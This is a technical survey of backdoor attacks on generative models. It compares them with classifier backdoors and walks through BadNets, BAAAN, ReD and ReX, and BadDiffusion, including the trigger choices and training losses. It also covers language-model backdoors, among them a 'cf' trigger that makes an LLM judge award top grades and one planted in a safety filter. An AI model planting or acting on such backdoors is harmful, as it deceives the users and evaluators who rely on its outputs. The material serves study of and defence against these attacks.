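# Backdoor attacks on generative models and how they differ from backdoors in classifiers

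## Backdoors, classifiers and generative models

A backdoor in a machine learning model is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a patch of pixels in a photograph, a word in a sentence or one odd value in a list of random numbers. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

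Most early research on backdoors dealt with classifiers, models that take an input and return a label such as "stop sign" or "spam". A generative model returns data instead, such as an image or a passage of text. An attacker who backdoors a classifier aims for a wrong label, but the target in a generative model can be anything from one fixed image to a whole distribution of outputs. Since 2020 researchers, reasoning from the simpler attack on classifiers, have warned in particular that fraud could evade the models companies use to spot anomalies and that attackers could make synthetic data unfair on demand.

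### The classifier backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) developed the version of the attack that most later research follows. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small neural network that read 99.5% of them correctly. They copied a random share of the training images, lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the clean images are always dark, and gave each copy a wrong label of their choosing. In one variant, they labeled every altered digit as the next digit up. They then trained the network on the originals and copies together in the usual way, sometimes adjusting a setting such as the step size so that training would converge.

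The resulting network misread 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. It gave the attackers' label to more than 99% of the stamped digits. The attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set.

Ordinary training produces this result because it lowers the average error over all the examples, including the stamped copies. The easiest way for the network to match the labels on those copies is to detect the pixel and let it override the digit. Gu and colleagues compare this to having one network that classifies the digit, a second that detects the trigger, and a last layer that chooses between their outputs. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, since the customer has specified the design, so the weights of the one network have to do both jobs. In the digit network, the researchers found first-layer filters that respond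 to the trigger.

They next attacked a detector for American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network misclassified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

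They also tested what happens when an unsuspecting user takes a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrains part of it on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. In a network without the backdoor, the sticker changed accuracy by only 2.5 points. The backdoor therefore survived retraining in a weakened form, but the attacker could no longer count on a wrong answer.

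Two numbers describe an attack like this. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's chosen result. For a classifier $F$, an input $x$ with true label $y$, a trigger $t$ and a target label $y_t$:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[F(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[F(x + t) = y_t]$$

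The attacker wants both to be high. A customer who tests the model on held-out clean data sees only the first, which is why a good score on a validation set is no evidence that a backdoor is absent. (*BadNets* itself reports error rates; its error of 0.56% on stamped digits is an attack success rate of 99.44%.)

*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors triggered by a speaker, credits Geigel with a neural network Trojan in 2013, before *BadNets*, which researchers often call the first backdoor attack. Geigel's Trojan hid a malicious payload in the network's weights and released it in response to a specific trigger sequence.

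### Two attacks that look similar

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. It can plant a backdoor, but it also has other uses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats "availability poisoning", which lowers a model's overall performance, as a separate category. In an early case, attackers sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and spam filters began to block legitimate messages. This kind of damage shows up in the usual performance figures, whereas a backdoor is designed not to. A backdoor also doesn't require poisoned data, since anyone with access to the weights can edit them directly.

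An attacker who uses adversarial examples leaves training alone and searches for a small change to an input that makes a finished, clean model get it wrong. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs, whereas a person plants a backdoor deliberately. A backdoor attacker picks the trigger in advance and can choose one that looks innocent. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise features of the input and treat them specially.

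Vassilev and colleagues add that, among attacks on predictive models, only backdoors require the attacker to control data both during training and when the model is in use. An attacker can trigger a backdoor in a street sign classifier by putting a sticky note on a sign, but getting the trigger into a generative model's input can be harder than planting the backdoor during training.

### Four kinds of generative model

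**Autoencoders.** An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder squeezes an input $x$ into a short list of numbers, and the decoder expands that list back into something of the original size:

$$x' = \text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(x))$$

Training reduces the reconstruction error, the difference between $x$ and $x'$, which for images is often the mean squared difference between pixels. A model trained only on normal records tends to reconstruct them well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error can flag possible fraud. A plain autoencoder mostly reproduces its input, but it is included here because it outputs data rather than a label.

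**GANs.** A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a noise vector $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ is a real image, and adjusts the generator to maximise

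$$\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))]$$

so the generator improves as its images earn higher scores. There is no correct image for any given $z$. The discriminator's score is the only thing that ties the generator to the training data, and whoever chooses the "real" images therefore decides what the generator will produce. Once training is over, users keep the generator and feed it fresh random numbers.

**Diffusion models.** A diffusion model learns to undo noise. In the standard formulation, which Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out in their survey, training mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

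$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees the noisy image and the step number, and training minimises the error in its prediction of the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

To make a new image, the user starts with pure noise and the network removes a little of it at a time, taking a thousand steps in some versions. Text-to-image systems also take a written prompt, which gives an attacker a second place to put a trigger.

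**Language models.** A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text by minimising $-\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$. To generate text, software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

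Clean accuracy has no direct counterpart in models like these, since an invented face is neither correct nor incorrect. For images, researchers mostly use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They run a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, an existing image classifier, and record its internal features. They then compare the two sets by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features:

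$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is closer. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs a backdoored model whose FID on ordinary noise is about the same as an honest model's. The score describes a whole collection, so a handful of bad images among thousands will barely move it.

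Attack success rate carries over more easily, provided that someone can tell from a single output whether the attack worked. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how targets in text have widened from wrong labels to fixed sentences and passages with a chosen sentiment. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which deals with models that take in both pictures and text, separately counts how often the planted behaviour appears with and without the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that switches a model from English to German and also tested strings that resemble the trigger to see how precise the backdoor was. None of these counts works when the attacker's target is a distribution, because a single output can't then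 show whether the attack succeeded.

### Three positions for an attacker

The weakest attacker can only plant training data and hope that the model's developer collects it. This is a reasonable hope because developers gather text and images from all over the web. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what it serves. Souly and colleagues measured how much planted text a language model backdoor requires. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, though producing gibberish is a modest goal.

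A supplier who trains a model for a customer can choose the data, rewrite the loss function or set weights by hand, and the model only has to pass the customer's acceptance tests. *BadNets* assumed an attacker of this kind. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of defences for a newer type of text generator, still assumes the attacker controls the whole training process.

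The malicious supplier is plausible because so few users train their own models. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn point out in *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) that StyleGAN, a well-known generator of realistic faces, took up to 40 days of GPU time to train, and that training also requires data and expertise. Companies without those resources will download a finished model, and tampering with a finished model takes far fewer resources than training one from scratch.

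The checks on such downloads were poor from the start. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository, which held 39 models. They found 22 linked entries with no checksum to confirm that the file was the intended one. Another entry had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known repository today, counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025.

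*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence community, calls it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on. However, it describes hidden triggers as not currently seen in the wild. The programme ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. Cruder attacks have turned up, such as model files that run malicious code on the user's machine. The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the programme had difficulty using its detection methods on large models.

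An insider has the supplier's access and also controls the running model's input. This extra power may add little against a classifier, because outsiders can often influence its input already, as with street scenes or emails. But a GAN takes its noise vector from the operator's own random number generator, which an outsider has no obvious way to influence. Rawat and colleagues therefore grade attackers by how much they control the noise, from full control, through control of a few values or knowledge of the random seed, to no control. There is little evidence that insiders tamper with models. Most of the cases that Reese and colleagues list are thefts of code or trade secrets. The closest to sabotage is a report that an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, interfered with model training.

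Until 2020, security research on generative models focused mainly on membership inference, which means trying to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) claimed to present the first backdoor attacks on autoencoders and GANs. In these attacks, an attacker who controls training chooses what the model will decode or generate when the trigger is present.

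## What a backdoor means when the output is a distribution

Salem and colleagues wanted their GANs, when triggered, to produce a distribution of images. Rawat and colleagues later stated that goal as two conditions on probability distributions, and these conditions apply to any model that turns random noise into data.

### The definition

Let $P_{\text{sample}}$ be the distribution from which users draw noise vectors, usually a standard normal distribution, and let $P_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of real data that the generator should imitate. An honest generator $G$ turns one into the other. The attacker picks two more distributions, $P_{\text{trigger}}$ over noise vectors and $P_{\text{target}}$ over outputs, and trains a generator $G^*$ such that

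$$\text{(O1) fidelity:}\quad G^*(Z^*) \sim P_{\text{target}} \ \text{ for } Z^* \sim P_{\text{trigger}}$$

$$\text{(O2) stealth:}\quad G^*(Z) \sim P_{\text{data}} \ \text{ for } Z \sim P_{\text{sample}}$$

where $\sim$ means "follows the distribution". In Rawat and colleagues' illustration, the generator draws handwritten digits from ordinary noise and colourful devil faces from trigger noise. Either of the attacker's distributions can shrink to a single point, so the definition also covers an attack with one secret noise vector and one fixed image.

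Gu and colleagues had defined the classifier version in terms of a customer and a supplier. The customer accepts a model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold $a^*$. The attacker wants to pass that test and also wants, for every input $x$ that contains the trigger,

$$F_{\text{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq F_{\text{honest}}(x)$$

where $l(x)$ is the attacker's label and $F_{\text{honest}}$ is the model that an honest supplier would have delivered. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) has a more recent version with a single target class, a trigger that changes the input only slightly, and success "with high probability" instead of on every input.

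| | Classifier | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | A real example, such as a photograph | Noise from $P_{\text{sample}}$ |
| Triggered input | An example with the trigger added | Noise from $P_{\text{trigger}}$ |
| Attacker's result | A chosen label for each input | Outputs that follow $P_{\text{target}}$ |
| Normal behaviour | Accuracy of at least $a^*$ | Outputs that follow $P_{\text{data}}$ |
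| Comparison with an honest model | The triggered label must differ | None |

Accuracy depends on whether each input gets its own correct answer, but (O2) does not. If a GAN swapped the images it makes from two equally likely noise vectors, its output distribution would not change, and users would have no reason to complain. If a classifier swapped its labels for an image of a cat and an image of a truck, it would misclassify both.

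The attacker's success also has to be measured over many outputs. Suppose the target is "the digits 0 to 4 in equal shares" and a triggered generator returns a 3. That is no evidence of success, because a clean generator also produces 3s. A triggered generator that produced only 3s would miss the target distribution, even though every image would be a permitted digit. Researchers therefore score a large sample of triggered outputs with FID. The classifier definition also allows untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as success, but (O1) always requires a specified target.

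Both definitions deal only with behaviour. Rawat and colleagues point out that an attacker can satisfy (O1) and (O2) perfectly by putting two generators in one file with a switch between them:

$$G^*(z) = \begin{cases} G_{\text{target}}(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a trigger} \\ G(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Anyone who looks at the network's structure will see the fork. "Stealth" in (O2) therefore means that the ordinary outputs don't reveal the backdoor, and an attacker who expects the customer to inspect the file must also hide the fork. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* likewise treats hiding a backdoor from people who inspect the weights as an aim beyond the minimum that makes something a backdoor.

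### How many triggers, and how rare

Rawat and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives two conditions that the trigger distribution must meet before training starts. One follows from (O1). A generator is a function, so each noise vector gives exactly one output, and ten triggers can give at most ten different images. The set of triggers must therefore be at least as large as the set of target outputs. If the target is a distribution in which no single image has positive probability, such as "photographs of shoes", the attacker needs a continuous range of triggers rather than a finite list.

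The other condition is that the trigger set must have probability zero under ordinary sampling. This follows from (O2) when the target and the normal data do not overlap. If ordinary sampling hit a trigger once in every thousand draws, one in a thousand ordinary outputs would be a devil's face. The real data contain none, so the outputs would no longer follow $P_{\text{data}}$.

Continuous distributions make it easy to have a great many triggers that never come up by chance. A flat sheet in three-dimensional space contains infinitely many points but has no volume, so a random point has no chance of landing on it. Rawat and colleagues built a trigger distribution this way from vectors of 100 numbers, setting the first 50 to zero and drawing the other 50 from a normal distribution. A single trigger can instead be a typical draw from $P_{\text{sample}}$, so that it looks ordinary but still has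 probability zero.

In practice, (O2) holds only approximately. The output of a standard neural network changes continuously with its input, so noise vectors very close to a trigger give images close to the target. Rawat and colleagues prove that if the triggers lie within the range of ordinary noise and there is a gap between target and normal data, some ordinary noise must produce abnormal output. The attacker can make that region tiny but can't eliminate it, so sampling could reveal the backdoor but may take many samples.

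The zero-probability condition no longer applies when the target and the normal data overlap. Rawat and colleagues give the examples of a generator of de-biased records whose target is biased records, and a generator of anonymised records whose target includes real personal details.

### Why adding images to the training set did badly

The obvious way to plant a backdoor in a GAN is to follow *BadNets* and add target images to the training data. Rawat and colleagues tried this and found that target images had to make up at least 10% of the training set for the attack to reach reasonable fidelity. At that level, stealth was poor and training became unstable.

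Ten percent was also enough for *BadNets*, where it did little harm to accuracy on clean digits. The difference is in what a training example contains. A poisoned example for a classifier pairs the trigger with a wrong label. A plain GAN's training set consists of images with no noise vectors attached, so nothing in a planted image links it to the attacker's trigger. With $n$ real images and $p$ planted ones, a GAN that learns its training data faithfully will produce targets from ordinary noise at the rate

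$$\frac{p}{p+n}$$

If 10% of the training data were poisoned, roughly one in ten ordinary outputs would be one of the attacker's targets, and a customer would notice that on the first page of samples.

This is a problem with plain GANs more than with generative models in general. When a model takes a label or a prompt, an attacker can pair the target with one in the training data. Wang, Kundu and colleagues did this with a small diffusion model of handwritten digits in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023). They added an eleventh class whose images were sevens with a square in the corner.

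### BAAAN's two discriminators

Salem and colleagues got around the missing link by changing the training procedure. They used two discriminators instead of one. The first, $D$, sees real images from the original data and images that the generator made from clean noise. The second, $D_{bd}$, sees images from the attacker's target distribution and images that the generator made from triggered noise. Each learns in the usual way to separate its real images from its generated ones. The generator then tries to maximise the average of its two scores:

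$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{bd}(G(z_{bd}))]$$

Here $z$ is clean noise and $z_{bd}$ is noise with the trigger. Since $D_{bd}$ never receives images made from clean noise, it rewards the generator for producing targets only when the trigger is present. Training for one goal can still interfere with the other because both depend on the same weights, and the formula gives both goals equal importance.

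The attacker sets the trigger by changing the last number in the noise vector to −100. A standard normal distribution gives a value beyond 5 in either direction less than once in a million draws, so −100 will not turn up by accident. Because the other numbers stay random, each triggered vector can give a different image. This trigger meets both conditions of Proposition 1, although Salem and colleagues chose it before Rawat and colleagues stated them.

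They tested the attack on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, such as planes and birds) and on CelebA (photographs of celebrities). Their GANs took a class label as well as noise. In the main experiment the target was a subset of the normal data:

| Dataset | Target when triggered | FID on clean noise | Compared with a clean GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits 0 to 4 | 4.4 | 0.8% worse |
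| CIFAR-10 | Cars, birds and planes | 8.7 | 1.25% better |
| CelebA | Female faces | 5.5 | About 2% better |

Salem and colleagues compared backdoored GANs given triggered noise with clean GANs generating only the target classes. The backdoored GANs had a somewhat higher FID, but the researchers considered the values comparable. When they made the target a single fixed image instead of a distribution, the triggered output matched it with a mean squared error of about zero.

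They also tested a target far from the normal data by training a CIFAR-10 generator to produce MNIST digits when triggered. Its FID was 8.7 on clean noise, 1.6% worse than a clean GAN, and 4.6 on triggered noise, 3.4% worse than a clean GAN. In the main experiment, the same FID of 8.7 was reported as 1.25% better than a clean GAN, so the clean baselines must have differed by almost 3%. Differences of a percent or two are therefore probably random variation, and the safe conclusion is that the backdoor did not visibly reduce image quality.

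The CIFAR-10 model that draws digits is the more persuasive demonstration, because nothing in CIFAR-10 would lead a clean model to draw them. In the subset experiments, the backdoor restricts the output to classes such as cars, birds and planes, which a user can already do with a clean GAN that takes labels as input. The backdoor moves that choice into the noise, where the user doesn't see it. This could still do harm, and Salem and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use it to generate unfair data, but it adds little to what the generator can draw.

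BAAAN's main limitation is that the attacker needs the training data and has to train a GAN from scratch alongside an extra network. Rawat and colleagues describe this as resource-intensive and delicate. The method also applies only to GANs.

### TrAIL, ReD and ReX

Rawat and colleagues replaced the second discriminator with a direct penalty. All three of their attacks minimise a loss of the form

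$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert G^*(Z^*) - \rho(Z^*) \rVert^2\right]$$

The function $\rho$ assigns a target output to every trigger. With one trigger and one target image, the fidelity term is the squared difference between the generator's output on the trigger and the target. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity counts relative to stealth, and any value from 1 to 100 gave an effective attack on the small GANs tested. The attacks differ in how they preserve the generator's normal behaviour.

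**TrAIL** (training with adversarial loss) uses the ordinary training loss as the stealth term. In a GAN, the discriminator still scores the clean images, which keeps the generated data close to the real data, while the penalty pushes the outputs from one small region of the noise space towards the target. As in BAAAN, the attacker needs access to the training data and the whole training procedure, but the method also works for other generators. Rawat and colleagues used it on a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose decoder can generate new data from noise.

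**ReD** (retraining with distillation) starts from a finished honest generator $G$. Its stealth term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert G^*(Z) - G(Z) \rVert^2\right]$$

so the new generator has to give nearly the same image as the old one for the same noise. This is stricter than (O2), which would allow the images to change places. In exchange the attacker needs no training data at all, because the honest generator supplies the right answer for any noise vector they care to draw. A downloaded model is enough.

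**ReX** (retraining with expansion) uses the same loss as ReD but leaves the original weights unchanged. The attacker widens some of the layers with new units and trains just the new weights. The old and new units work separately until the last widened layer adds their contributions, so the new units only have to learn to contribute almost nothing for ordinary noise and the right correction for the trigger. ReX also requires only a finished model, but the resulting model is larger than the original and the added weight matrices contain conspicuous blocks of zeros.

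Rawat and colleagues compared the attacks using a devil's-face icon as the target, because it looks nothing like a digit or a photograph from CIFAR-10. They drew five triggers at random from the ordinary noise distribution and averaged the results. Target distortion is the squared difference between the triggered output and the icon.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | MNIST target distortion | MNIST FID | CIFAR-10 target distortion | CIFAR-10 FID |
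|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest GAN) | – | – | 7.68 | – | 51.43 |
| BAAAN | Data and training procedure | 0.143 | 9.71 | 1.023 | 54.31 |
| TrAIL | Data and training procedure | 0.156 | 7.88 | 2.261 | 53.56 |
| ReD | A finished generator | 0.008 | 7.04 | 0.003 | 51.52 |
| ReX | A finished generator | 0.407 | 6.98 | 0.003 | 51.63 |

All of these distortions are small, and the triggered images look like the icon to the eye. TrAIL does not clearly beat BAAAN, since its FID is better on both datasets but its copy of the icon is worse. The clearer gain comes from starting with a finished model. ReD and ReX stayed within a fraction of a point of the honest FID on CIFAR-10, and the attacker never needed to see a training image. (The honest FID of 51 here and Salem and colleagues' figure of about 9 come from different GAN designs, so comparisons only make sense within each paper.)

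ReD and ReX also worked better than TrAIL with unusual triggers. When Rawat and colleagues used a noise vector of all zeros as the trigger, TrAIL's FID on MNIST rose from 7.9 to 277.5, which means the generator had stopped producing usable digits. ReD's FID stayed at 7.1 and ReX's at 7.0.

A single icon is the easiest target and barely calls for a definition in terms of distributions. Rawat and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which a digit generator had to produce varied images of clothing when triggered. They used the triggers whose first 50 values are zero. For $\rho$, they trained a separate GAN to draw clothes from 50 random numbers and used its output as the target output for each trigger. Both attacks embedded a whole distribution. The clothes from ReD had an FID of 0.97 and those from ReX 3.67, compared with 0.41 for the separate GAN (lower is better). But on ordinary noise,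 ReD changed the digits far more than ReX did, with an average squared difference of 17.3 against 0.86.

The trade-off was sharper in audio. Rawat and colleagues backdoored a model that generates one-second clips of Bach on the piano so that it played a drum sound on ten chosen triggers. ReD and ReX reproduced the drum about equally well, but the average change to the ordinary clips was 3,028.9 with ReD and 1.4 with ReX.

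### StyleGAN in under a day

Rawat and colleagues also put a backdoor in StyleGAN, a face generator. This took less than one day on a single Tesla V100 GPU, compared with more than 41 days to train the model on the same hardware.

The attack relies on StyleGAN's structure. The model converts a noise vector of 512 numbers into another vector of the same length, then copies that vector to 18 places in the part of the network that generates the image. When the 18 vectors are identical, the result is a face, but when they differ, the same network can generate many other things. The researchers searched for 18 vectors that would make it generate a stop sign. They then replaced the copying step with a trainable layer and used ReX to train that layer to output the stop-sign vectors for one trigger and the usual copies for every other input.

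The new layer added 4.7 million weights to the original 26.2 million, an increase of about 18%, which Rawat and colleagues judged large but not enough to raise immediate suspicion. Across 10,000 ordinary samples, pixel values changed by just over 2% on average. The stop sign was easy to recognise but had visible flaws in the middle. This shows that an attacker needs few resources to tamper with an expensive generator when the target is one image. The experiments with whole target distributions used much smaller models, so the resources needed to hide a second population of faces in StyleGAN are less certain.

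### Hard cases

One could call a classifier a generator with a very small vocabulary, since it also produces an output from an input. Wang, Kundu and colleagues cover both in one framework, where a classifier estimates the probability of a label given the input and a generative model estimates the whole distribution of outputs given the input. They count an attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's expected error on clean and on triggered inputs stays within a constant multiple of a clean model's error on clean inputs.

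On triggered inputs the unification works well. A classifier backdoor with one target label is (O1) with all of $P_{\text{target}}$ on that label. On clean inputs (O2) turns out to be too weak. A digit reader that ignored the picture and gave random labels in the right proportions would satisfy (O2), because its labels would follow the right distribution overall, and it would be worthless. The condition has to hold separately for every input $x$:

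$$G^*(\cdot \mid x) \sim P_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The definition needs the same correction for text-to-image systems, since a user who asks for a horse needs a picture of a horse, however good a picture of something else might be. Rawat and colleagues' definition suits models whose input is pure noise and means nothing to the user. Which definition applies therefore depends mainly on whether the input carries a request, and only partly on whether the output is a label or a picture.

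*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines a backdoor attack on a language model as one in which the attacker trains the model in the usual way on a mixture of clean and poisoned prompt-response pairs. The response can be an essay or a single word. When it is a single word such as "safe", the attack is hard to tell from one on a classifier.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied language models that grade other models' answers from 1 to 5 in *BadJudge*. They chose 10% of one judge's training examples, inserted the meaningless word "cf" and set the grade to 5. They also trained a second model to put "cf" in all its answers. The judge's average grade for that model rose from 1.5 to 4.9, and the share of top grades rose from zero to 93.8%. On clean answers, the judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini 42.5% of the time before the attack and 45.0% after it. Although the judge also writes comments to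 explain its grade, this is a classifier backdoor apart from the model's architecture, and they measured it with attack success rate and a form of clean accuracy.

Their other results show how that measurement can mislead. They backdoored a small safety filter, a language model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, and reached an attack success rate of 82.9%. But the filter already gave the attacker's preferred answer 45.0% of the time before any poisoning. In another test, the attacker wanted a competitor's model to get the lowest grade, which it received 96.2% of the time after the attack and 68.8% of the time before. An attack success rate is only informative when compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model, unless the target is something an unpoisoned model would never produce.

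The same language model can also carry backdoors of both kinds. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* tests one backdoor that makes a model describe a dog in a picture as a boat, which is a wrong label written as a sentence. Another makes the model insert a set phrase, and a third makes it refuse to answer. It makes more sense to classify an attack by its target than by the type of model.

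When the target overlaps the normal data, the generative definition can wrongly count an untampered generator as backdoored. For example, $P_{\text{trigger}}$ could be an untampered digit generator's ordinary noise distribution, restricted to the vectors that produce the digits 0 to 4. Triggered outputs are then always from 0 to 4, so (O1) holds with those digits as the target. Ordinary outputs are normal, so (O2) holds as well.

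The vectors can also be found automatically. In *Hijack-GAN*, Wang, Yu and Fritz (2020) steered two untampered face generators, one of them StyleGAN, without access to their weights. They generated faces, had an existing classifier label them for attributes such as gender, age and glasses, and trained a small network to predict those labels from the noise alone. They then followed that network's gradient to adjust a noise vector step by step until the face had the attribute they wanted. Someone who can choose the noise can therefore get only female faces from an untampered model, which is close to what BAAAN's CelebA backdoor does.

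Gu and colleagues' definition requires the triggered result to differ from an honest model's result on the same input. For generators, the same requirement would be a third condition, that $G(Z^*)$ does *not* follow $P_{\text{target}}$ when $G$ is honest. Salem and colleagues compared their triggered GANs with clean GANs set to generate the target classes, which measures image quality. To test the third condition, one would feed the clean GAN the same noise vectors with −100 at the end and check whether its output also favours the target.

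A milder version of the problem remains when the target lies outside the normal data. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) searched for noise vectors that would make normally trained GANs reproduce images from entirely different datasets. They used gradient descent on the noise, with a penalty that kept its statistics close to those of a normal draw. The results looked close to their targets for a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, and almost all of the noise vectors passed statistical tests for ordinary noise. The reproductions were more accurate with longer noise vectors.

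The search has limits that a planted backdoor does not. When Rawat and colleagues searched generators with no backdoor for their devil's face, the closest image they found was at a squared distance of 820.6 for the MNIST model and 263.2 for the CIFAR-10 model. After ReD, the trigger produced the face with a distortion below 0.01 in both models. The attacker had also chosen the trigger in advance, whereas Pasquini and colleagues had to use whatever noise vector the search found.

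Still, their result weakens one argument that Rawat and colleagues make about harm. They expect a company's compliance officer to shut down a generator on learning that it could produce offensive images, even if no one outside can set the trigger. But generators without a backdoor can also produce some unwanted images, given the right noise. A company that wants to treat backdoored models differently needs evidence that someone planted the behaviour, or at least that a model without a backdoor would not produce similar images from the same noise.

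## Where the trigger sits and who sets it off

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the model's input, and the kind of input determines who can put it there. Image generators usually draw their starting noise out of the user's sight, so users usually can't put a trigger there. But users write their own prompts and often paste in text or pictures from strangers, which may contain a trigger. Some poisoned models give bad output on ordinary requests, so anyone can set them off without knowing a secret trigger.

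### Noise

The first attacks on diffusion models put the trigger in the starting noise, as BAAAN did with GANs. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced one of these attacks, BadDiffusion. The attacker is a supplier who fine-tunes a public model on altered data with an altered loss and uploads the result. The customer checks the model's FID and then generates images with standard software.

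As with a plain GAN, adding target images to the training data would not connect them to a trigger. BadDiffusion makes the connection by changing how training adds noise. For a poisoned example, the attacker starts from the target image $y$ and blends in, along with the usual noise $\epsilon$, a second image $r$, an ordinary training picture with the trigger pasted on:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

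At the early steps, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1, the mixture is almost all target. By the last step $T$, the target is gone and $x'_T \approx r + \epsilon$, which is noise centred on the triggered picture instead of on zero. Training on the steps in between teaches the network to turn triggered noise back into the target.

The network must also follow that route inside the customer's software, which contains nothing about $r$. At each step the software computes

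$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the noise for one step, $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to $t$, and $\sigma_t z$ is a little fresh noise. To find what the network must output, subtract $r$ from the poisoned mixture:

$$x'_t - r = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(y-r) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

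This is ordinary diffusion applied to the picture $y - r$. The usual step is therefore correct for $x'_t - r$, and adding $r$ back gives the average that the software should reach:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x'_t - (1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon\right)$$

The software's formula has no $r$ term, so the network has to supply it. Setting the two averages equal gives the output that the attacker wants:

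$$\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t) = \epsilon + \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,r = \epsilon + \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,r$$

BadDiffusion keeps $\epsilon$ as the training target for clean examples and uses this expression for poisoned ones. Since $\alpha_t$ is close to 1, the extra term is at most about half of $r$. The software subtracts the extra term along with the noise, which gradually turns the triggered picture into the target image.

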